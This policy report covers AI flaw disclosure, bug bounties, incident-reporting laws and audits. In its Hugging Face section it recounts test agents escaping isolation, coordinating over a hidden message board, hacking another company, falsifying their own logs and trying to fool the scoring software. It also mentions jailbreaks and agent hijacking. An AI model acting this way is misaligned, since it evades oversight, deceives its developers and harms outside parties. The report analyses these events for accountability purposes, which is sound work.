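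In 2024 Anthropic and Meta reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. A researcher whose finding embarrassed a company would have to trust that company to judge fairly, so the proposal rules out leaving the decision to the company's sole discretion. Even then, a company's promise couldn't bind prosecutors, so the proposal also calls for government guidelines and, where appropriate, legal protection.

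### Protection in 2026

Some companies have moved towards the proposal. OpenAI read an early draft of it and then extended its safe harbor to model vulnerability research and academic safety research. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* still found that no major foundation model developer offered comprehensive protection. Piao and colleagues found some form of safe harbor in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that didn't, but a clause can count as a safe harbor even if it covers only conventional security research.

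In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bounty programs for other organizations, introduced a standard safe harbor for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). CyberScoop reports that it is meant to cover AI safety research and other work on unintended behavior, as well as security. Organizations that adopt it promise to treat good-faith AI research as authorized and not take legal action over it, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026). They also grant limited exemptions from their terms of service and support researchers if third parties bring claims over authorized work.

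These promises resemble the legal half of the 2024 proposal, and a standard text saves researchers from having to interpret a different policy for each company. But the safe harbor is voluntary for HackerOne's customers and covers only AI systems the adopting organization owns or controls. If a company builds a product on another developer's model, its promise may not protect someone who attacks the underlying model. The promises reported by Help Net Security also don't include an appeals process for suspended accounts.

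A researcher in 2026 therefore has better protection than in 2024, but still has to check each company's terms before testing.

### What developers pay for

Bounties have grown faster than these protections. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public program for safety problems that don't count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). Quinn reports that it pays up to $7,500. In July, OpenAI doubled the reward in its private program for biological risks (OpenAI, 2026). In November, it raised the rewards in its separate security program, as Pogorelec reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026).

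The Claude Help Center's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) gives Anthropic's terms for people who look for jailbreaks, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports Google's.

| Program | What it rewards | Top reward | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Vulnerabilities in ChatGPT, Codex and other core products | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | Technical security flaws |
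| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked agents, leaks of proprietary information, evasion of account controls | $7,500 | Excludes jailbreaks |
| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biosafety challenge | $50,000 | By application, with a confidentiality agreement |
| Anthropic, model safety | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed biological information | $35,000 | By application, with a confidentiality agreement |
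| Google, AI products | Security and abuse flaws | $30,000 | Excludes jailbreaks, prompt injection and alignment problems |

OpenAI's highest security reward is about 23 times its highest public safety reward. The gap may partly reflect the damage a serious security hole can do, but it also gives a skilled researcher who needs the money a reason to look for stolen passwords rather than dangerous behavior. The dosage error would fit none of these programs neatly. Under its safety program, OpenAI decides case by case whether to reward other flaws that lead directly to harm and have clear steps for repair. Google directs people to a feedback feature inside its products for content problems, which is convenient for users but not enough for a finder who wants a publication date and a shared report for several developers.

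The biology programs pay well for an important class of flaw, but they depart from coordinated disclosure. Participants in Anthropic's program may not publish a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after Anthropic has fixed the problem. In exchange, they get up to $35,000 and free access to a version of the model with its current safeguards. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a working jailbreak could help someone build a weapon and might work on other companies' models. But participants could publish how many jailbreaks they found and how long the fixes took without revealing the details, and the current terms require Anthropic's consent for that too.

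### Would protection shelter attackers?

Under the 2024 proposal, safe harbor protection depends on what people do, so a criminal can't qualify just by claiming to be a researcher. An attacker who steals data or uses a jailbreak to commit fraud has broken the conditions and can still be sued or prosecuted. HackerOne likewise gives research done for extortion as an example of bad faith. Having to get a company's permission might hold back careful researchers but is unlikely to stop a serious attacker.

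This answer works well for lawsuits, which come after the event and leave time to examine what someone did, but less well for technical protection. If a company stops blocking an account because the owner claims to do research, an impostor could extract dangerous information before anyone reviewed the case. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities and nonprofits approve researchers in advance and give them traceable credentials, with the approving organization responsible for any misuse. For the most dangerous topics, such as biological weapons, advance approval seems necessary, because a later ban can't take the information back.

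Brundage and colleagues also want safe harbors to be targeted and conditional on established good practice, so that they don't leave a gap in liability. That condition could exclude an amateur who finds a real flaw but handles it clumsily. One solution would be to offer everyone legal protection for harmless tests but exempt only approved researchers from safeguards.

### Would reports teach misuse?

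Publishing a flaw can also show others how to exploit it, and a waiting period doesn't help when the flaw can't be fixed. If people have already downloaded a model's weights, for example, the developer can't make them install a safer version. Under its policy, Transluce can withhold details that would mainly help malicious users, especially for models with downloadable weights. It can still disclose that a weakness exists, and may give the developer more detail than the public.

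Keeping a flaw secret can also harm users, because attackers may find it on their own while users remain unaware of it. How much to disclose depends on how much the report would add to what an attacker could easily discover. A working prompt that extracts instructions for a pathogen would add far more than a table of the wrong painkiller doses a model gives in Swahili, which would add almost nothing.

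Collecting evidence of some flaws can be illegal. A researcher who tests whether an image generator will produce child sexual abuse material may commit a crime by possessing the result, whatever the motive. FLARE-AI blocks such reports from its normal channel and directs the reporter to specialized authorities. This keeps illegal images from reaching developers, but giving researchers a lawful way to test for the problem would take a change in the law.

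## Reporting incidents and deciding what to make public

If someone takes an overdose on the chatbot's advice, the dosage flaw has led to an incident. Outsiders may know only that a person was harmed, while the developer holds the conversation logs and has the most to lose from publicity. Several governments therefore require developers to report serious incidents.

### How a reporting duty works

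A reporting duty has to define which events count, who reports them, to whom, how fast, and what the public learns. California's duty is in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. It applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury.
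- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behavior.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

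The developer must report the incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The report includes the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also file reports, but the office is only required to review those from developers.

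These definitions leave out some serious events. A single fatal overdose would probably not qualify, because nobody lost control of the chatbot and one death is far below the catastrophic threshold. Theft of a model's weights would not qualify under the first definition until somebody was hurt, although a warning would be most useful before the thief used the weights.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. It sets no minimum number of victims, so a single death qualifies. The voluntary code of practice gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. They then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the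 incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois General Assembly's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) resemble California's law but have shorter deadlines. The National Law Review gives the Illinois dates and penalties.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU, AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
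| Training compute that brings a model under the rules | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations, as a presumption |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
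| Start of the duty | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | August 2025 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Illinois, like California, shortens the deadline to 24 hours when lives are in imminent danger.

A short deadline lets the authorities respond sooner, but the developer may have to report before it knows what happened. California deals with this by letting developers amend their reports. A harder problem is that California's deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that monitors its models poorly will find fewer incidents to report.

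The public learns little from California's system. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and officials may share them only with other parts of government. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information. The legislature reasoned that publishing the incident reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold details of a weakness that hasn't been fixed, but other developers won't learn how to avoid the same accident from an annual total.

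In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for future policy, since governments might otherwise have to choose between acting too early and acting too late. They also say California will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. A four-item form with a "short and plain statement" may not provide enough detail.

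### What incident databases can and can't measure

Voluntary databases are open to anyone and cover many smaller harms. The AI Incident Database collects news articles and other public accounts, and its editors group those about the same event. A typical entry names the system, who allegedly developed and deployed it, and who was allegedly harmed. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically finds incidents in the news. MITRE, an American nonprofit that does research for the government, runs a scheme for organizations to share anonymized accounts of attacks on AI systems and failures in them.

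These collections are useful for learning what kinds of harm occur. Brundage and colleagues used one this way when they tested their four categories of risk. But the number of entries doesn't measure how often harm occurs, because an event enters a collection only if somebody notices it, connects it to AI and reports it. A person who gets a worse loan offer because of a faulty model may never find out.

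The number of incidents in a database doesn't by itself show how often AI causes harm. Suppose a database adds 100 incidents one year and 200 the next. If people used AI four times as much in the second year, the rate per use may have halved. If journalists became twice as interested in AI, the amount of harm may not have changed. Harm could also have grown tenfold in a country whose newspapers the database's editors don't read. To estimate a rate, researchers would need to know how much people used each system and what share of incidents reached the database, and they usually know neither. A simple count also ignores how serious each incident was, so a death counts as much as an invented footnote.

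Compulsory reporting reduces this dependence on journalists, but it covers only events that the developer has noticed and that are above a legal threshold. An increase in reports might be good news if it came from better monitoring.

### How the Hugging Face incident became public

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents' cybersecurity skills in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet.

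Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to tell the public about the attack, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16. The company said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but it didn't know whose models were responsible. It had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Although the account was incomplete, users could act on it immediately by replacing their access tokens, as the company advised.

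OpenAI's own security alert came on July 19. The next day the company connected the activity to the Hugging Face attack, and on July 21 OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

OpenAI could have understood the incident much earlier. According to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who responded to a related outage on July 5 did not know the significance of those observations. Their team repaired the affected software, and the tests resumed. A 15-day or 72-hour reporting deadline would have done little to shorten the delay unless the law treated the May observations as the discovery of an incident.

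More details came out slowly. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on July 24 that neither company had given the exact date of the attack, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions the day before. By July 28, Hugging Face had published a 23-page reconstruction. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) compared it with OpenAI's much shorter update. That update also gave new details, including that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter accounts on four other services.

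On August 5, OpenAI told a security conference that the agents had coordinated the attack through a secret message board. Two reports followed on August 26, a 37-page report by OpenAI and a 91-page report by outside investigators (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

SB 53 may not have required a report of this incident. The incident caused no known deaths or injuries, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion, so it would qualify only as a model deceiving its developer in a way that raised catastrophic risk. The agents did look for ways to falsify their own records, but mainly to fool the software that scored their test, so lawyers could argue either way. The EU code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches seems a better fit. California keeps the reports confidential, so the public can't look up whether OpenAI filed one.

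### The outside investigation

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behavior. This was separate from the pilot in which they tested OpenAI's monitoring that summer. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the findings from six days on site.

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. On July 21, OpenAI had said the models broke in to obtain test solutions, but the investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring software worked. The agents already had a way to produce the answers, but wrongly believed the software would check how they had obtained them.

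The investigators got better evidence because they kept asking for more. They had planned to stay for two days, working from about 285 records of agent activity that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually supplied a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300 records. To check whether the records were complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their records had written well over 95% of the relevant messages.

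Several limits remained:

- OpenAI defined the period as June 26 to July 13, and the investigators looked almost entirely at the last week. The earlier message boards and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems were out of scope.
- They answered seven agreed questions about the agents, including one that OpenAI added about whether the test itself had contributed. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs.
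- They could not run the internal model responsible for most of the attack.
- At least 7% of the records contained places where an agent had falsified the log of its own actions. All the cases they found were small and obvious, but a more skillful falsification might have escaped them.

The AI agents that did much of the analysis added to the uncertainty. They produced well over a thousand pages that were hard to check. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying and to describe malicious actions too kindly. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

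The central findings still have value despite this. The number of messages and the existence of the attack don't depend on an AI agent's judgment of character, and the investigators checked what they could by hand. Their accounts of what individual agents intended deserve less confidence.

Wijk and colleagues took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They admit that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but the admission is a direct example of the pressure on evaluators to keep developers willing to invite them.

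METR had already described what a fuller investigation should cover, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports its call for such investigations. The OpenAI investigation did not cover three of METR's topics: whether the incident was part of a pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behavior. OpenAI addressed the causes in its own report, but the outside investigators didn't see it before publication and were not asked to confirm it.

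### California's lawsuit

It is now up to a court to decide whether the incident was part of a pattern. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

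According to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* points out that the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. If both figures are right and count the same kind of event, the public had heard about no more than a third of the incidents. Some of the others may have been minor, but outsiders can't judge that without descriptions.

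No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified. It told the Associated Press that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the behavior, including by publishing technical and independent reports (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Anthropic and Meta have both said their AI systems broke into places they shouldn't have, but these similar incidents don't explain the difference between 27 and 80.

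Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them. On September 16, OpenAI published a framework committing it to lean towards transparency even when unsure how significant an incident was. This is sensible because a company's first impression can be wrong, as OpenAI's response to the July outage showed.

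Lawsuits can also discourage openness. California based its case partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, so another company might decide it is safer to publish less. A legal duty to report makes silence less attractive, because a company can then be penalized for not reporting. However, California's maximum penalty for failing to report, $1 million, is small for a company of OpenAI's size, and the duty applies only if the event meets the definition.

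### Choosing the audience

Developers can tell some people about an incident without telling everyone. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI informed three groups that each needed different information. It told the maker of the vulnerable software about the weaknesses, notified the owners of affected services, and briefed its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety for the company's board.

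For each finding, the developer can ask who could act on it and who could misuse it. The table applies this test to findings from the incident:

| Finding | Who can act on it | Who could misuse it | Suitable audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely used software has an unknown weakness | Its maker, then everyone who runs it | Attackers, until users install a fix | The maker at once, users when a fix is ready, then the public |
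| Agents used exposed credentials on other services | The account owners and the services | Anyone who obtains the credentials | The owners in private, with a general notice to the public |
| Isolated agents can communicate through shared software | Other developers that run similar tests | Few people, if the description stays general | Other developers at once, then the public |
| Staff saw warning signs that did not reach the people in charge | The board and the regulator | Almost nobody | The board and regulator at once, the public after a short inquiry |
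| The company lost control of agents a certain number of times | Regulators, lawmakers and customers | Almost nobody | The public |

Hugging Face published another finding that easily passes this test. When its staff tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, so the staff ran an open-weight model on their own computers instead. Any security team can prepare by setting up such a model in advance, and an attacker gains almost nothing from knowing about the problem.

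Misuse here has to mean harm to other people. If it also included a competitor using the number of incidents in its advertising, or a lawyer using it in court, a company could justify hiding any bad news. Trade secrets are harder, because a description of a training method may be valuable to rivals and also help explain why the agents misbehaved. The developer could give the full description to a regulator and publish the part that other companies need to avoid the problem.

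Incident reports can also help other developers, who often share suppliers and methods but are easy to overlook as an audience because they are competitors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links to a report that misconfigurations at one testing firm, Irregular, led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. An early warning from the first company affected might have spared the others, but a confidential report to one state would not have reached them.

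A regulator can compare reports from several companies and notice patterns that no single company could see. A board can delay a release or replace a manager, which a regulator may have no power to do. But board members share the company's interest in good publicity, so it is a poor choice to report findings about the company's own conduct only to them.

Sometimes a finding can't be shared with everyone who needs it without also reaching people who would misuse it. If thousands of companies run the vulnerable software, a warning to all of them will soon reach attackers. In that case, as with flaw reports, the developer can publish a general warning first and the details once a fix is available. Each restriction on publication should have a date on which somebody other than the developer reviews it. SB 53 sets no such date for the incident reports it keeps confidential.

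## Whether findings lead to fixes

Audits and incident reports document problems, but the developer usually decides what happens next. It can repair the system fully or partly, or wait until people lose interest.

### The steps of a repair

Suppose a developer receives the Mombasa pharmacist's report that its chatbot gives double the correct painkiller dose in 18% of its Swahili answers. The company has to confirm the flaw by putting the same questions to the same version, then rank it against other flaws. If 10,000 people ask in Swahili each month, about 1,800 get a wrong dose. If two million ask in English, where the error rate is 0.5%, 10,000 do. A company that ranks flaws by the number of wrong answers will fix the English one first, although a Swahili speaker is 36 times as likely to get a wrong dose.

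The next step is to choose a remedy. Retraining the model may correct the error at its source, but it takes time and can change other answers. A filter that recognizes dosage questions and shows the package leaflet is quicker, but it will miss questions worded in unexpected ways. The company could also have the model refuse dosage questions in Swahili, which would remove the correct answers along with the wrong ones, or it could withdraw the product. None of these remedies helps a person who has already taken an overdose, so compensation is a separate matter.

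Somebody then has to retest the chatbot, and to keep testing it, because a later update can bring the error back.

| Step | Who can make the company do it | Where it tends to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the flaw | A regulator or court that can demand records | The company calls the report out of scope or can't reproduce the flaw |
| Rank it | Hardly anyone, though publicity can help | The flaw affects few paying customers |
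| Apply a remedy | Courts, regulators, and customers large enough to matter | The company picks a cheap, narrow remedy |
| Retest | A court settlement or contract; outsiders can retest public products themselves | The company announces a repair and nobody checks it |
| Watch for its return | A settlement that requires regular reports | Attention and money run out |
| Compensate people | Courts, or governments for their own systems | Victims don't know what happened or can't prove the cause |

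The last column is a judgment based on individual cases, not a measurement. In recent AI cases, the process seems to stop most often at the retest. After the summer pilot at OpenAI, for example, the only public evidence that the company had patched its monitoring system was its own statement.

### Gender Shades and its follow-up

The best evidence that a public audit can change products is old and concerns face analysis rather than chatbots. Gender Shades, a study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested in May 2017 how accurately products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (the maker of Face++) classified faces as male or female. It used photographs of members of parliament, chosen to include similar numbers of women and men and of lighter- and darker-skinned people. The products made most of their mistakes on darker-skinned women.

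Buolamwini and Gebru sent each company the results in December 2017 without identifying the other two, and published all three names in February 2018. IBM released a new version within 66 days, and Microsoft and Megvii took a little over six months.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had not named, Amazon and Kairos. None of the companies had received the photographs in the meantime. The gap in the table is the difference in error rate, in percentage points, between the groups each product classified worst and best.

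| Company | Named in the first audit? | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |

The three named companies' error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men.

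Some evidence suggests that being named caused the improvement. IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they released their updates, and the largest gains were for the group that the audit had highlighted. But nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so Raji and Buolamwini draw no conclusion about how fast the unnamed companies improved. If Amazon's overall error had fallen from 15% to 8.7% over the same period, it would have improved about as much as Microsoft without being named. The named companies were also not a random selection, since the first audit chose them partly for their place in the market. The comparison could also understate the effect, because unnamed companies could read the audit too, and Kairos responded to it publicly.

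The retest also covered only gender classification, so a company could have fixed its classifier and still sold other software that mistook one Black woman for another. A 2019 US government study of 189 face recognition algorithms examined verification, in which software checks whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones.

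To improve its data, IBM built a more varied collection of faces from Flickr photographs without giving the people in them a chance to consent. In June 2020, during protests over racial justice, IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon paused sales to the police for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to the police until a federal law regulated the technology. The audit had helped make the case against these products, but because of the protests it is impossible to say how much it contributed to the companies' decisions.

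### Later studies of what audits achieve

Researchers have since looked at many more audits, though with weaker methods. *AI auditing* reviewed 341 academic studies from 2018 to 2022, and work by journalists, governments, law firms and others, and found that only some audits led to accountability. The effects of academic audits were often unclear. Those that publicly named a company and were then taken up by journalists, activists or regulators tended to produce the most visible changes. Foxglove, a British legal nonprofit, combines its investigations with lawsuits and petitions. Its work helped reverse the use of an algorithm that graded school exams, and it stopped the Home Office from using another to sort visa applications.

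*The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) traces how organizations came to abandon algorithms and concludes that large audits of particular systems were highly effective in getting them abandoned. But a study of abandoned algorithms can't show how many audits achieved nothing. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) points out that most audits are internal, so the public may also never hear about the repairs that follow. In one case that did become public, Twitter acknowledged flaws in its image-cropping algorithm and stopped using it for most image previews.

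None of this research is as strong as the Gujarat experiment, where researchers randomly assigned factories to the new kind of audit. Researchers could come closer by testing 20 products, publishing the results for a random ten, and retesting all 20 six months later. They would have to exclude dangerous flaws, because it would be unfair to withhold those from half the companies, but the design would work for ordinary errors such as wrong opening hours.

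### Government testers at OpenAI

A more recent case shows that repairs can be quick when the developer wants them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In July 2025, CAISI found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken control of a session and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought that attackers couldn't exploit the weaknesses, but then combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day of CAISI reporting them.

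The British institute worked with OpenAI for longer, on safeguards against biological misuse. From May to August, its testers attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and the testers attacked again, with meetings about once a week. The institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product, changed how it enforced its policies, and trained its classifiers further. According to OpenAI, the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. Its testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but they needed sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings while developing them, so a real attacker would probably have lost their account before finding one.

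This is better evidence than a company's announcement of a fix, because the people who broke the safeguards tried again afterwards. Still, most of the public account comes from OpenAI, which doesn't say that it resolved every report. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, credits CAISI's research with concrete security improvements but refers readers to the companies' own posts for the details (NIST, 2025). The UK AI Security Institute does the same.

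The result also applied to the safeguards of summer 2025. When the institute later tested GPT-5.5, it found a universal jailbreak for malicious cybersecurity requests. The earlier repairs evidently did not protect everything OpenAI released afterwards, although the old flaw had not necessarily returned, since the model and the kind of misuse were both different.

How long a repair lasts depends partly on how general it is. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on its classifiers. Anthropic patched some weaknesses individually, but it responded to one universal jailbreak by restructuring its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attacks. Restructuring takes more work, but an attacker can often get around a patch by changing a few details.

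Both companies took part voluntarily. Ticong points out that when Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 out of the British institute's pre-release testing, the institute lost its chance to test the safeguards while Anthropic could still change them before launch. The institute could examine the model later, but by then customers would already be using it with any faults the institute found.

### Chatbots and voting rules

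Repairs to ordinary errors have been harder to track. In October 2026 the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested how seven chatbots answered real voters' questions about the American midterm elections. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. When asked about a Michigan district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones.

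The results depended more on the chatbot than on the question. On voting questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four, and ChatGPT one time in ten.

Anthropic replied that some of Claude's main safeguards may have been inactive, because the researchers did part of the testing through an API, the interface that programs use, rather than the website. The objection is reasonable, since voters mostly use the website. The nonprofit answered that it had compared the two in a separate internal study and got similar results. If it published that comparison, others could judge who is right.

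Microsoft said it had improved how Copilot responds to election questions and was still testing and refining it. It gave NPR no error rate from before or after the change. Suppose Copilot got 25 of 100 questions wrong in October and 15 of 100 in a retest. The true improvement could be anywhere from zero to about 21 percentage points, because chance alone can produce a difference of that size. With 400 questions in each test and the same error rates, the improvement would be between roughly 4 and 16 points. A retest therefore needs more questions than most people would expect, unless the improvement is large.

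It also has to use the same questions and scoring. Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026) compares the nonprofit's results with those of Forum AI, a company that evaluates models. Forum AI found at least one factual error in almost 40% of election answers from eight models, while the nonprofit found a clear factual error in 5.1% of answers to all its questions. The two may have asked different questions or counted errors differently, and the news agency that reported Forum AI's figure did not explain the method behind it. A company that wanted to show progress could compare its own score on an easy test with an outsider's score on a hard one.

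Companies had heard similar complaints before. AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* (2024) describes a workshop in which election officials and AI researchers rated more than half of the answers from five models as inaccurate. At the time, Anthropic promised a feature within weeks that would give voters accurate information. The tests are too different to show whether chatbots improved between 2024 and 2026, but the problem clearly continued after Anthropic's promise.

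NPR published the October results on November 2, one day before the election. Even a fix within one business day would have come too late for anyone who had relied on a wrong registration deadline.

### Why outsiders have to retest

A company that tests its own fix has the same conflict of interest as one that tests its own product. After Gender Shades, IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, but Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only answers with at least 99% confidence. This can be a sensible way to describe a product that gives no answer when its confidence is low, but the result isn't comparable with one from a test that counts every answer.

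An outside retest can also show that a fix covers only the place where people had noticed the problem. In January 2026, xAI faced an outcry because its chatbot Grok was producing undressed images of real women and children. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that xAI first restricted image generation on the social network X to paying users, while anyone could still generate images in the separate Grok app. Quartz adds that non-paying users could still edit images on X. xAI added further restrictions within a week, according to *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026).

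Nine journalists then tested the chatbot. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reports that it still sometimes produced such images after the journalists said that the people shown did not consent. Reuters also found that Grok's public account on X, where the scandal began, no longer produced the images in such large numbers. Someone who checked only that account would have concluded that the fix worked.

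A retest that asks only one question can also make a problem look fixed when it isn't. NPR asked five chatbots which candidates to vote for, and all five declined at first. After one or two more messages, such as one saying that the user was in a hurry, four of them listed candidates who suited the user's politics.

The clearest example of a repair that meets its target without doing much good comes from advertising. In 2022 Meta settled with the US Department of Justice over claims that its system showed housing ads to some groups more than others. Meta agreed to reduce the "variance" of these ads. The variance is half the sum of the differences between each group's share of the eligible audience (weighted by how many ads its members see) and its share of the times the ad appeared. If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience but men see only 40% of the showings, the variance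 is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%. The variance by gender had to be no more than 10% for 91.7% of housing ads shown at least 1,000 times.

This target is based on how many times an ad is shown, not how many people see it. If an ad was shown once each to 600 women and 400 men, the company could bring the variance to zero by instead showing it once each to 500 women and twice each to 250 men. The ad would then reach 750 people instead of 1,000, with fewer women and fewer men seeing it.

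Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested Meta's repair by running pairs of identical real ads, one with the repair and one without. The repair reduced the variance, but the ads reached fewer people for the same money. They also tried dividing an advertiser's budget between groups. This reached more people in every group than Meta's method did, so fairer delivery did not require this loss of reach.

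Meta's repair already had an outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, which Meta proposed and paid with the Justice Department's consent. Every four months, Guidehouse recalculated the variance from figures that Meta supplied and compared it with the target. Guidehouse ran no ads of its own and received no information about cost, so it could confirm that Meta had met the target but could not have discovered that fewer people saw the ads. Imana and colleagues found this out with only the access of an ordinary advertiser.

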